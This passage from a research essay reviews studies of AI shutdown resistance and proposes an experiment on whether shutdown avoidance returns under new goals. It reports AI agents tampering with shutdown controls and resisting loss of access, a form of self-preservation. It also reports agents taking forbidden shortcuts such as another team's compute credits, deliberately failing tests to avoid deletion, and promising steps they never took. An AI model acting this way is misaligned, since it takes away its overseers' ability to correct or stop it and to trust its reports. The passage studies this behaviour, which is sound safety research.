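| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

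Some apparent resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking the model to stop, and a model that stops for anyone isn't necessarily safer. But doubt doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first.

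Failures were rarest in all three sets when the message said the team had cancelled the task. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. Cancelling a task makes finishing it worthless, so V falls and a derived reason to continue should disappear. The requests also differed in wording, so this result is only suggestive.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models take a forbidden shortcut when it helps with a task. In one of its seven tasks, the agent has to finish some analyses before the machine it is using goes out of service. It can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Other tasks involve shortcuts such as taking computing credits from another team.

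Ten models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the honest route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The honest route was still open in those runs, so the shortcut added little to the chance of success, however valuable the task was. The result is therefore consistent with the interference condition, even though a more valuable task should make interference more worthwhile.

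The highest recent rates come from Zhang and colleagues, whose agents had to make decisions about themselves instead of obeying an order. The 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes overall, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the user didn't get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), while their rate of resistance to shutdown requests was near the middle.

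Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in almost two-thirds of these episodes, yet it disobeyed only about 1% of authorised shutdown requests in the terminal tasks. Zhang and colleagues defined resistance more broadly, to include objecting before complying and handing the decision back to the user. Handing the decision back accounts for much of Claude Haiku 5.5's 61% rate. Their basic scenarios also combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and no one checking the agent's work. A model that obeys a clear order may still favour itself when given the choice.

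Some comparisons in that study varied only who or what would suffer the consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. But they broke a cost-cutting rule at least as often to save an ordinary software tool (64%) as to save themselves (51%), though the difference could be chance. A tendency to protect whatever seems useful could explain the rule-breaking, but not the deliberate test failures.

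An agent's statements are a poor measure of self-preservation. In 35% of the self-preservation episodes, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. Suspicion of a test does not explain the behaviour away either. In the episodes for which the researchers had its reasoning, Kimi K3 called the situation a probable test 95% of the time but still showed self-preservation in 29%.

### A direct test of regeneration

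None of these studies removes shutdown avoidance under one goal and then looks for it under others. *ShutdownMod* comes close to the second step, because it uses the same requests across many tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals and found harmful behaviour under all of them, at rates from 2% to 84%, but that test involved leaking documents and no threat of replacement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* trained self-preservation into models instead of removing it, and tested them on 36 new scenarios.

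A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose one model and one shutdown cue. The wording of the warning, the chance of shutdown and the ways of blocking it stay the same throughout.
2. Write a wide range of goals, such as cataloguing maps, tutoring a student and managing a budget. For each goal, prepare one version in which shutdown would ruin the work and one in which it would not, because the work is complete or an equally good system will take over.
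3. Measure how often the model avoids shutdown in every version.
4. Train the behaviour away under the first goal only, and check that the model can still do that job well. Activation steering, which Davaripour tried on a small model, could serve as a second method of removal.
5. Repeat the measurements under the other goals. Compare the results with those from a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training.

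If the model didn't go back to avoiding shutdown under any of the other goals, the training would probably have taught it to accept shutdown in general. If it avoided shutdown again only where shutdown would ruin its work, that would suggest, as in the simpler test described earlier, that avoidance is a subgoal derived from its current goal.

Some doubt would remain even then, because a model could have learned a habit of protecting unfinished work. To help tell such a habit from planning, researchers could vary the size of the job and how much the model loses by blocking the switch. A planner's choices should follow the interference condition, while a habit need not. Researchers could also replace the familiar ways of avoiding shutdown with ones the model is unlikely to have seen in training, since a habit would be less likely to carry over to them.

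The test needs a model that already avoids shutdown often enough. Four of the seven models in *ShutdownMod* failed to comply with at most about 1% of requests on the two sets of benchmark tasks. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes about 760 runs for each version of each goal. Researchers could instead start with a model that resists more often, or train one to do so, but then the behaviour they removed might already have been a trained habit.

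How the model receives its goals also matters. Prompting is the easiest method, but it leaves the model's other goals in place and makes it hard to rule out confusion about which instruction takes priority. A commenter on Google DeepMind's reanalysis suggested instilling goals through further training, and one of the researchers expected this to make shutdown resistance stronger. Overwriting a goal inside the network would match Wentworth's proposal most closely, but researchers would first have to find a target they can replace in a language model.
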